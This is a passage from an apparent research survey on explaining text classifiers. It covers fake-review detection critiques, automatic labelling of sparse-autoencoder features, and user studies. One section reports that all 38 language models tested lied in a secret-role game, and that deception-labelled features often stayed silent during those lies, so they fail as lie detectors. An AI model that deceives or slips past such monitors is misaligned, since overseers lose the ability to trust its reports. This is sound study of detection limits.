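Accuracy rose for all four models, by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Qu and colleagues conclude that the phenomena capture real patterns and are not entirely hallucinated. But recall rose for all four models while precision fell for three, and every model labeled more reviews deceptive than it had without the phenomena. Half the reviews were fake, yet without the phenomena the models labeled only 14 to 32% of them deceptive. A model that labels too few reviews deceptive can become more accurate just by lowering its threshold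 for that label, without learning anything about fake reviews.

In the study by Ott and colleagues, for example, three students judged whether reviews were fake. Counting a review as fake when at least two students thought so gave an accuracy of 58.1% and an F1 score for fake reviews of 0.36. When one student was enough, the same judgements gave an accuracy of 60.6% and an F1 score of 0.61.

F1 is a particularly poor measure here. Calling every review deceptive without reading any gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the best F1 in the first test (0.658, by Haiku 4.5 with the phenomena). Qu and colleagues are also too harsh when they describe the unaided models as no better than random guessing. They base this on an average F1 of 0.476, but all four models were more than 50% accurate.

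#### Separating suspicion from skill

Signal detection theory offers a measure that separates the two effects:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of fake reviews that the model calls deceptive, $F$ is the share of genuine reviews that it calls deceptive, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. Under the theory's usual assumptions, $d'$ rises when a judge gets better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones, but not when the judge merely becomes more inclined to call reviews deceptive, which leaves $d'$ unchanged.

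For GPT-5 mini, the phenomena raised $H$ from 36.1% to 44.9% and $F$ from 5.9% to 9.4%, so $d'$ fell from 1.21 to 1.19. A greater tendency to label reviewers as fake can therefore account for its whole gain in accuracy. For Haiku 4.5, $d'$ rose from 1.01 to 1.08, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1.02 to 1.07, so this tendency accounts for roughly half of their gains. Nova Pro's $d'$ rose from 0.47 to 0.77, as it found 70 more fakes and mislabeled two fewer genuine reviewers. If the runs with and without the phenomena were independent, chance could change $d'$ by up to about 0.2, so only Nova Pro's improvement is clear.

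Other experiments confirm that a prompt can change how often a model judges statements truthful much more than it changes the model's accuracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four language models with prompts based on seven theories of deception. Across 700 statements from five datasets, accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%.

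Their sample included 200 of the Chicago hotel reviews. With a prompt based on the theory that liars leak emotion through their faces and behaviour, the models labelled 17% of these reviews deceptive and were 63.0% accurate. With a prompt based on the theory that honest people give details someone could check, they labelled 43% deceptive and were 71.9% accurate. The values of $d'$ were 1.23 and 1.19, so accuracy can differ by nine points, twice the largest gain in the first test, even when skill is nearly the same.

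Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, also found that language models lean towards "truthful" when the prompt is simple and towards "deceptive" when asked to reason step by step.

Another weakness of the first test is that it uses the same reviews that supplied the words. Part of any word's apparent strength in those reviews is due to chance, and a phenomenon written to fit the word will fit the same chance pattern. The effect is probably small, because nine general sentences carry over less of that pattern than 30 coefficients would, but confirming this requires a test on new reviews.

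### Do the phenomena hold in other cities?

For the second test, Qu and colleagues used the reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles. They first had to turn each phenomenon into a number that logistic regression can use. Their number is the probability that a language model would write review $r$ if its prompt described phenomenon $p$:

$$P(r\mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

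The review consists of the words $w_1$ to $w_n$, and the prompt was "Write a hotel review that", followed by the phenomenon. The researchers used Gemma 7B, an open model that gives a probability for every possible next word. Each review thus gets nine scores. They trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on the other cities:

| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reviews called deceptive |
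|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 74.0% | 83.6% | 59.6% | 0.696 | 171 of 480 |
| Nine phenomena | 71.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 0.752 | 308 of 480 |
| Both | 77.9% | 86.0% | 66.7% | 0.751 | 186 of 480 |

Qu and colleagues interpret the higher F1 scores as a sign that the phenomena transfer better than the words. When the phenomena are used alone, however, the higher score again depends on flagging more reviews as fake. This catches more fakes than using the words does, but it also wrongly flags 102 of the 240 genuine reviews, compared with 28 for the words, and accuracy is lower.

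The result for both sets of features together is better evidence. The classifier that uses both gets 19 more reviews right than the one with words alone, because it finds 17 more fakes and wrongly flags two fewer genuine reviews. That difference would be statistically significant if the two classifiers disagreed on fewer than about 94 of the 480 reviews, but the number of disagreements wasn't published.

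#### What the scores measure

Even this gain may not come from the phenomena, because $P(r\mid p)$ depends mostly on unrelated things, such as the length of the review. Suppose Gemma gives each word of a review a probability of 5% on average. A review of 100 words then has a probability of about $10^{-130}$, and one of 50 words about $10^{-65}$, which is $10^{65}$ times higher. If a phenomenon makes every word in the longer review 2% more likely, so that 5% becomes 5.1%, the review's probability rises only by a factor of $1.02^{100}$, or about 7.

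If the software uses logarithms of the scores, logistic regression can learn to subtract one logarithm from another, which cancels most of what the scores share. But it can also use the shared part. The fake reviews in the original 800 are about as long as the genuine ones, so length should not help much there. The fake reviews could still be more predictable, for example because people who have never seen a hotel write more generic sentences. Nine scores that all measure how generic a review is could transfer to other cities even if every phenomenon were false.

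A simple correction is to compare each score with the score for a neutral prompt $p_0$, such as "Write a hotel review:".

$$s(r,p) = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_0)}$$

In the example, this gives $100 \times \log 1.02$, or about 2, and the enormous differences due to length disappear. Another check would be to run the whole test with nine irrelevant prompts. If a classifier using the scores from those prompts also reached 77.9%, the original result could not be attributed to the phenomena.

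#### How far the transfer goes

Qu and colleagues deserve credit for testing on a second dataset at all. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of research in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and found that only 24% of 6,136 models had been tested on independent data. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimate an accuracy of 81.1% in cross-validation and 76.4% on a different dataset.

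But the second dataset resembles the first, since crowd workers wrote the fakes in both. Velutharambath and colleagues compared several deception datasets and found that the predictive cues were weak and differed between datasets. They suspect that many of the cues are artefacts of how researchers collected the texts. Nobody has tested the nine phenomena on commercial fakes or on fakes written by language models. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell model-written product reviews from real ones.

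### Are the predictive words necessary?

A language model might come up with equally good phenomena without the word list. In the third test, Qu and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 write two more sets, one from its prior knowledge alone and one after reading 30 genuine and 30 fake reviews drawn at random. It then classified the Chicago reviews with each set:

| Phenomena in the prompt | Accuracy | Reviews called deceptive | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged | $d'$ |
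|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 504 | 117 | 1.01 |
| From the predictive words | 69.6% | 620 | 153 | 1.08 |
| From 60 sampled reviews | 62.7% | 545 | 171 | 0.71 |
| From prior knowledge | 59.9% | 710 | 276 | 0.51 |

The phenomena from the words were clearly the best of the three sets. The other two were worse than having no phenomena, so a poor conjecture does harm. A person who used such a list to learn to spot fakes might also get worse at it, even if every item sounded sensible.

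This is also the closest the study comes to a control for suspicion. The phenomena from prior knowledge made Haiku 4.5 more suspicious than those from the words did, but its accuracy still fell by seven points. So the content of the phenomena matters, and suspicion alone doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

Prior knowledge may have failed because these fakes don't show the usual signs of lying. Earlier research had linked lying to negative emotion and to fewer uses of "I". Ott and colleagues found the reverse in their favourable reviews, where the fakes had more positive words and used "I" more often. They suggest the writers wanted to praise the hotel and stress that they had been there. A language model that looked for the usual signs in these reviews would often be wrong.

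The comparison with sampled reviews is less fair because the word list summarizes what a classifier learned from 1,600 labelled reviews, while the other prompt contained 60. The difference in accuracy could come from the amount of data rather than its form.

Examples can work well if the language model can test its hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) presents ExperiGen, a system in which one language model reads five random examples at a time and proposes a hypothesis. A second model chooses a statistical test, runs it on the data and reports the result, and the first then revises the hypothesis.

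On deceptive reviews from a different source than the training data, GPT-4o was 85.2% accurate with the resulting hypotheses and 69.4% without any. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 85.1% with the full system, 74.5% when each hypothesis got only one attempt, and 65.3% when the system saw no examples. The benchmark and language models differ from Qu and colleagues', so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that using a single prompt, which Qu and colleagues name as a limitation of their method, makes the results much worse than they could be.

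### Better controls

Four changes to the first test would show much more clearly whether the phenomena are real:

| Control | What to do | Result that would count against the phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reviews | Choose the words and write the phenomena using ten of the hotels, then test on the other ten | The gain disappears |
| Irrelevant phenomena | Use nine statements of the same style with no link to the labels, such as "Deceptive reviews mention the weather" | The irrelevant statements help as much |
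| Shuffled labels | Randomly reassign "genuine" and "deceptive" among the 30 words before asking for phenomena | The resulting phenomena help as much |
| One at a time | Add each phenomenon to the prompt alone | Most of them have no effect |

Holding out whole hotels, as Ott and colleagues did, is better than holding out random reviews, because a classifier can otherwise learn details of a particular hotel.

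The last control matters because Qu and colleagues tested the nine phenomena only as a set. The set could do well because of one good phenomenon even if the other eight were useless, so the doubtful reading of "helpful" could be accepted without any evidence of its own. Asking the language model for a probability instead of a yes or no would also help in every comparison, because the researchers could then report the AUC, which doesn't depend on how readily the model answers yes.

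A more direct check, which needs no classifier, is to have someone who doesn't know the labels mark whether each review shows the phenomenon, then compare the shares of fake and genuine reviews that do. Suppose a phenomenon appears in 240 of the 800 fake reviews and 160 of the 800 genuine ones. The difference of 10 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so it remains statistically significant even after correction for nine tests. But calling a review fake whenever it shows this phenomenon would be right only 55% of the time. A phenomenon can therefore be real and still hardly improve a classifier, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't prove it false.

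A language model can label the texts, though it makes some errors. Sengupta and colleagues tested this on 1,000 social-media texts, and the best model's labels matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.80.

### Which reason explains "Chicago"?

A phenomenon that passed all these checks would be a real pattern in the reviews, but the classifier still wouldn't be using it. The classifier uses only single words, so it treats "Chicago" the same way in "the James Chicago" and "back to Chicago". A real pattern may also fail to explain the word that prompted it. For instance, fake reviews could well list amenities without detail, but "towels" could be predictive for some other reason.

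At least three reasons could explain why fake reviews mention "Chicago" more often. Qu and colleagues attribute it to promotion of the hotel's full name, and Lai and colleagues to the lack of specific places in an imagined stay. A third possible reason is the marketing assignment. The crowd workers had just seen the hotel's name and website, while TripAdvisor users were presumably writing for a page that already showed the name and the city. All three reasons predict the same pattern, so none of the three tests can distinguish them.

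Counting where "Chicago" appears can separate the first two explanations. If the full name is the reason, the extra mentions should be inside hotel names, and if imagination is the reason, they should be elsewhere. The fake review of the James has two mentions inside hotel names and one elsewhere. A researcher could also replace every hotel name with "the hotel" and retrain the classifier. If the coefficient of "Chicago" fell to about zero, the hotel names would explain the original coefficient.

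One existing result supports the explanation based on names. Ott and colleagues also found that "Hilton" was among the strongest signs of a fake review. Every hotel in their data has 20 genuine and 20 fake reviews, so the word must be predictive because the writers of fakes used the name more, not because Hilton hotels attracted more fakes.

Whether they did so because they were lying or because of the assignment is harder to tell. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, examined this kind of problem with smartphone reviews. They had crowd workers write honest and fake reviews of phones they owned, and fake reviews of phones they didn't own. They also collected reviews by verified buyers on Amazon. Then they trained classifiers on different combinations:

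| Difference between the fake and the honest reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60 to 70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66 to 74% |
| Honesty and source (crowd workers or Amazon) | 84 to 87% |
| All three | 88% |

The Chicago reviews match the last row, because the people who wrote the fakes had not stayed at the hotels and came from a different source from the real reviewers. Classifiers also reach about 88% on these reviews. Hotels may differ from phones, but much of what the Chicago classifier learned could be how crowd workers differ from TripAdvisor users. In that case, some of the nine phenomena describe crowd workers and would pass any test on data with the same flaw.

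In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a statistically significant sign of a Republican speaker in a collection of speeches from the US Congress. A method that draws hypotheses from features inside a neural network accepted this link. ExperiGen found it too, but also checked which party controlled Congress at the time. The phrase belongs to routine business, which the majority party runs, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the link reversed.

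The equivalent check for "Chicago" would be to show the same websites to crowd workers who really stayed at these hotels and ask them for honest reviews. If they name the city as often as the writers of the fake reviews did, the word is a sign that a crowd worker wrote the review, not that the review is fake.

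## Explaining features inside neural networks

Unlike a word such as "Chicago", the features that large neural networks learn for themselves have no names. Researchers have to find out what such a feature responds to before they can ask why it predicts a label. Most research has been on this first step, and it uses versions of the approaches that explain words.

### Features without names

A neuron is a single number that a network computes from its input, and the size of that number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in one layer as a combination of more readable parts. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token, the SAE approximates it as

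$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that direction is present. The SAE is trained to make the approximation accurate while keeping nearly all the $z_j$ at zero. Each $z_j$ is an SAE feature, and one model can have millions of them, too many to label by hand.

To explain such a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most, which resembles a training-data explanation. They mark the tokens where it is active and keep the surrounding words, as in a nearby-word explanation. A language model then turns this material into a short label, much as it turns attributions into a narrative. Deciding which texts to show is harder than for a word feature such as "problems", which is either in a review or not, because a learned feature can be active to any degree.

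### Writing and scoring a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used version of this process. They ran two open language models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave another language model 32-token snippets, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. One of the resulting descriptions is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end.

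A language model that is given the label but not the activations then makes predictions about further snippets. In detection, it predicts which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

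Suppose that 100 snippets activate the football feature and 100 do not. Using only the label, the language model picks out 80 of the first group and wrongly picks 10 of the second. The detection score is the average of its accuracy on the two groups:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{100}+\frac{90}{100}\right)=0.85$$

Guessing would give a score of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues took ten activating snippets from each tenth of the activation range. If the language model found all ten of the strongest snippets, a test that used only those as activating examples would give the same label a score of 0.95.

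One published label, about female pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 for detection and 0.88 for fuzzing. Another, which covers nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", would fit almost any sentence, and it scored 0.68 and 0.56.

### From GPT-2 neurons to current practice

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and scored the labels by simulation. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates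 even among the labels with the most confident scores.

SAE features were easier to label than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored much higher than labels for neurons, and that neuron labels scored only slightly higher than labels for the features of an untrained SAE.

Some newer systems run experiments before settling on a label. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes labels and another writes texts to test them. Other models examine how strongly those texts activate the feature, then accept, reject or refine each label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a simpler procedure to label features that help detect AI-written text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a label of at most 20 words from ten documents drawn from across the activation range, including some that don't activate the feature. It then uses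 the label to predict the activation level of 50 documents.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and treats every feature label as a hypothesis. It rates the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected texts that activate the feature, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen texts, including some that don't activate the feature. Stronger evidence comes from testing near misses, which resemble the activating texts but lack the property in the label, and from showing that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

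### Why the strongest activations mislead

The texts that activate a feature most are extreme cases, like the outliers that dominate influence functions. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from these texts were good at ruling out inactive snippets but missed many that activated the feature weakly. Sampling texts from the whole range of activations produced labels that scored higher on average, but it could make them too broad to be useful.

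A feature's strongest examples also depend on the collection of texts. Suppose a feature responds to any negated complaint, such as "no problems" or "without pain". In a collection of car-product reviews, its top texts would all be about car products, and a language model might label it "reliable car parts". If nothing in the collection activates a feature, the feature looks "dead" and gets no label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for the model Gemma 2 were dead in this sense.

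Even a perfect description of the texts that activate a feature leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 for detection.

### Describing a feature by its effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote labels from the words that a feature makes more or less likely. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

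$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $w$ contains one score per token. A language model writes the label from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random texts, then records which tokens' scores change most.

In one example, a feature activates on texts about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature produces phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would reveal alone.

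The researchers tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with each of two other features. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

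Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information usually worked best. For 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the researchers also compared the two labels by hand:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
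|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label describes a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Two labels for the same feature can therefore both be correct and still give readers quite different impressions.

Output labels also helped to activate dead features. In the residual stream, the running state that each layer updates, 62% of dead features responded to at least one text generated from their output labels or promoted tokens. But many needed only a start-of-text marker and a single token, which proves that they can activate but doesn't show what they do in ordinary text.

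An output-based description would be less informative for a classifier. A classifier outputs class scores, so amplifying a feature shows only which class it supports and how strongly, which is the same information a coefficient gives.

### Labels as hypotheses about an outcome

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that connects learned features to an outcome such as a star rating. The method first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains an SAE on the embeddings. A regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero then selects the 20 features that best predict the outcome. For each feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the method keeps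 the description that best separates 100 further texts of each kind.

In the final test, GPT-4o mini marks whether each label applies to each held-out text, and a regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome. This step doesn't use the features. It resembles conjecture-then-validate, but each hypothesis gets its own test.

Movva and colleagues also derived how accurate a label must be. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

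$$S_{\text{label}} \ge S_{\text{feature}} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(P(\text{label absent}),\,P(\text{feature inactive}))}$$

Precision and recall here measure how well the label picks out the texts that activate the feature. Suppose texts that activate a feature are positive 30 percentage points more often than others, and both the feature and the label are absent from 95% of texts. If the lower of precision and recall is 0.85, then $\delta$ is about 0.16, so texts that match the label must differ from the rest by at least 14 points. If it is 0.7, $\delta$ exceeds 0.30 and the formula doesn't guarantee any difference.

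*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that 45 of 60 labels significantly predicted the outcome in held-out news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, after correction for multiple tests. Three other methods each produced 20 to 24 significant hypotheses. One of them predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but its most predictive hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, restated the rating. Individual labels were weak predictors. For headlines, no significant label had an AUC above 0.58 by itself, but all 20 labels together reached 0.69.

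In the speeches, the phrase "oil companies" is much like "Chicago". Earlier research had found that it was a sign of a Democratic speaker, but the phrase alone doesn't show what Democrats were saying about oil companies. The corresponding HypotheSAEs label is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". Removing the critical speeches, as with the negated reviews for "problems", would test whether criticism explains why the phrase predicts a Democratic speaker.

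All the speeches date from the Congress of 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both houses. The use of some phrases, such as "I ask unanimous consent", depends on which party has the majority, and researchers can't detect this by testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for chosen variables when selecting features. To account for majority control, they would need speeches from other Congresses.

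### What a high score can hide

It is easy to score well on some tests of feature labels without reading the labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in snippets that activated the feature and 3.6 in those that didn't. A rule that only counted the marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. This rule used advance information about how many marks the inactive snippets had, but a rule without that information was also more accurate than the language models on 500 other features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

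The language models themselves don't appear to have used the number of marks, and the labels contain information. When Chen cut new snippets at random positions, which removed the clues about where the feature was active, simulation scores averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is still hard to interpret on its own, though Chen did not find that rankings based on such scores are wrong. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

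High scores don't show that the model has learned anything interesting. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores were similar to those for the trained version. The features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to label. Simple features can therefore make the average score high even if the labels for more abstract features are poor.

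A label can also be accurate but too general to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features, though the experts' notes mention differences between them, such as activity mainly in algebra or scientific text. In total, 82.1% of the features shared a label with another. That figure may be unusually high, because the 15 most common labels all concern nouns, verbs or pronouns, which suggests that the experts concentrated on grammar. McCann expects automatic labels to be worse but didn't test them. McCann proposes scoring a label on texts that activate its feature but not a similar one, and on texts that activate the similar feature but not the labelled one.

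### Deception features that stay silent during lies

Failures would be most worrying in features that people want to use as warnings. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested language models in a game where a player with a secret role could win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. The paper also examined features of Gemma 2 with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most were inactive in most of the lies, and only one, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

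They also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning these features down didn't stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature labelled as banana-related did stop it from mentioning bananas.

In a separate experiment on insider trading, unlabelled features activated differently when the model made the illegal trade than when it refused. But in a parallel analysis with labelled features, the most distinctive ones included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The difference may therefore reflect the content or format of a trade rather than dishonesty.

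These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. The lies also took place in a game, and *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) warns that apparent deception by language models can be hard to distinguish from role-play. The paper also describes deception detectors that respond to the topic of deception instead of to deceptive behaviour.

The same distinction could explain the silent features. A language model writes a label from texts about betrayal and manipulation, so "deception" may accurately describe their topic. But the feature won't necessarily be active when the model that contains it lies. Before using it as a lie detector, developers would need to measure its activation on known lies and on honest texts about deception.

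## What user studies show about each kind of explanation

An explanation can match the model and the data without helping the people who read it. User studies test this by giving different groups different explanations and comparing their answers. Most of these studies measure whether people accept a feature or a prediction, and few measure whether they understand it.

### Phrases, examples and label shares

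Qu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with 300 people who had experience of online shopping and writing reviews. Each person judged four unintuitive words from one product category, two that predicted positive reviews and two that predicted negative. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of six versions of a website. One version had no tools. Three had a single tool: sample reviews, up to five typical phrases for each sentiment, or a pie chart of the word's label share. The last two combined the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. Every version used the same 200 words, with one person judging each word, so no version had easier words than another.

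Participants first moved a slider to show whether the word was positive or negative. They then listed scenarios in which a reviewer might use it that way, and answered yes or no to whether the AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Without tools, people chose the right direction 50% of the time. They chose the right direction and also answered "yes" 25% of the time. The table shows how each version compared with having no tools, where "higher" and "longer" mean a statistically significant difference:

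| Tools | Right direction | Right direction and "yes" | Valid scenarios | Time spent on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No clear change | Higher | Higher | Longer |
| Phrases | Higher | No clear change | Higher | Longer |
| Label share | Higher | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Examples and label share | Higher | Higher | No clear change | Longer |
| Phrases and label share | Higher | Higher | Higher | Longer |

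The pie chart helped people judge direction because they could read the answer off it without thinking about the word. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the sign of the word's coefficient, which usually agrees with the majority label. The phrases helped without showing any counts, which is more impressive, but a word with few convincing phrases for one sentiment may have had a visibly shorter list on that side, which would hint at the answer.

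Examples may still help people judge direction despite this result. With 200 judgements in each version, two versions have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

#### Acceptance or understanding

The correct answer to the question about strong evidence was always "yes", because every word had passed the removal check. Participants didn't know this, but anyone inclined to agree with an AI system would have done well.

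The score also counts a "yes" only when the direction is right, so it rises whenever more people get the direction right. Suppose half the participants say "yes" whatever they see. If a pie chart raises the share of correct directions from 50% to 80%, the combined score rises from 25% to 40%, even though nobody has become more willing to trust the word. The study therefore cannot separate people who understood why a word was good evidence from people who went along with the chart.

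The scenarios come closer to measuring understanding, but they have a similar weakness. A scenario was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that sentiment was wrong. Someone who wrongly took "problems" for a negative sign could write "constant problems with the charger", and the scenario would count as valid. People who had phrases or reviews on the screen could also copy from them. About 88% of the scenarios were concrete examples of this kind, so the measure mostly shows whether people could find a natural use of the word. It doesn't show whether they knew why that use was more common than the opposite one.

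The coding was also somewhat subjective. Three of the researchers independently coded 30 lists of scenarios and reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One of them then coded the rest.

#### Ratings

After the fourth word, participants saw their own judgements beside the AI system's and filled in a questionnaire. The label share alone had helped them choose the right direction, but it did not improve any of their ratings of the system. Both combinations improved ratings of agreement with the system, understanding, helpfulness, trust and ease of use. Participants' confidence stayed close to "moderately confident" in every version, and no tool made the work feel significantly harder or easier.

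Qu and colleagues conclude that a combination of tools is best, but they compared each version only with the one that had no tools. They ranked the versions by counting significant results, which is weaker evidence than testing the combinations against the single tools. They also made 95 comparisons (five versions on 19 measures) and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. About five would be significant by chance even if the tools had no effect. Far more than five were significant, so the tools clearly had effects, but an isolated result deserves little weight, such as the finding that sample reviews helped people list valid scenarios when shown alone but not when shown with a pie chart.

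### Conjectured reasons for fake-review words

In a later crowdsourced study, Qu and colleagues had 220 people try to recognise fake reviews. When working without an algorithm's help, those who received phenomena conjectured by language models did significantly better than those who saw only the predictive words. This is a better test than asking people whether a model should use a word, because participants had to judge reviews, and agreeing with everything would not have helped them.

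Reasons may not work better than good examples, which helped about as much as written rules in experiments by Lai and colleagues. The gain also may not carry over to a real travel site, because crowd workers wrote the fake reviews.

Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had judged Chicago hotel reviews with the help of a classifier's predictions. In one phase, they saw only highlighted words, and in the other, each word came with a phenomenon. The highlighted words alone confused all eight. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". When people couldn't find a reason for the highlights, they ignored them or made up a reason, much as the engineering students had done in interviews by Lai and colleagues.

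When given the phenomena, all eight participants reasoned about patterns in the reviews instead of single words. This is to be expected, since the phenomena are descriptions of patterns. The interviews are good evidence of how people use such explanations, but not of whether the participants judged the reviews more accurately.

### Similar cases and feature scores

Overreliance means following a wrong prediction, and an explanation can increase it by making the prediction seem authoritative. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared how two kinds of explanation affect overreliance in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants decided from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

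Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's predictions while thinking aloud. For eight cases they saw LIME scores, shown as a bar chart for income and as coloured words for biographies. For the other eight they saw the two most similar training examples, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The models were normally right 75 to 81% of the time, but the researchers picked cases so that participants saw ten correct predictions and six wrong ones.

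The participants were right about 61% of the time alone, 62.5% with LIME and 71% with similar examples. The model was right on 62.5% of these cases, so only the examples helped people to do better than either they or the model could alone. Adding the published counts for the two tasks together shows where the difference came from:

| Model's prediction | Person's first answer | Right in the end, with LIME | Right in the end, with examples |
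|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

When the model was right, people's final answers were right in 114 of 130 cases, whether they saw LIME scores or similar examples. When the model was wrong, the number of right answers fell from 31 to 16 out of 78 after people saw the prediction with LIME scores, but only from 38 to 34 with similar examples.

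Most of the examples' advantage came from showing people that the model had been wrong about similar cases. In 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, it had also been wrong about both of the similar examples, and people were right in 20 of these. They were right in only 14 of the other 55. The model was never wrong about both examples when its own prediction was right, so two wrong examples were a reliable sign of an error. The examples mainly helped people see when to doubt the model. They did less to explain how it worked, although a few participants noticed new features by comparing the biographies.

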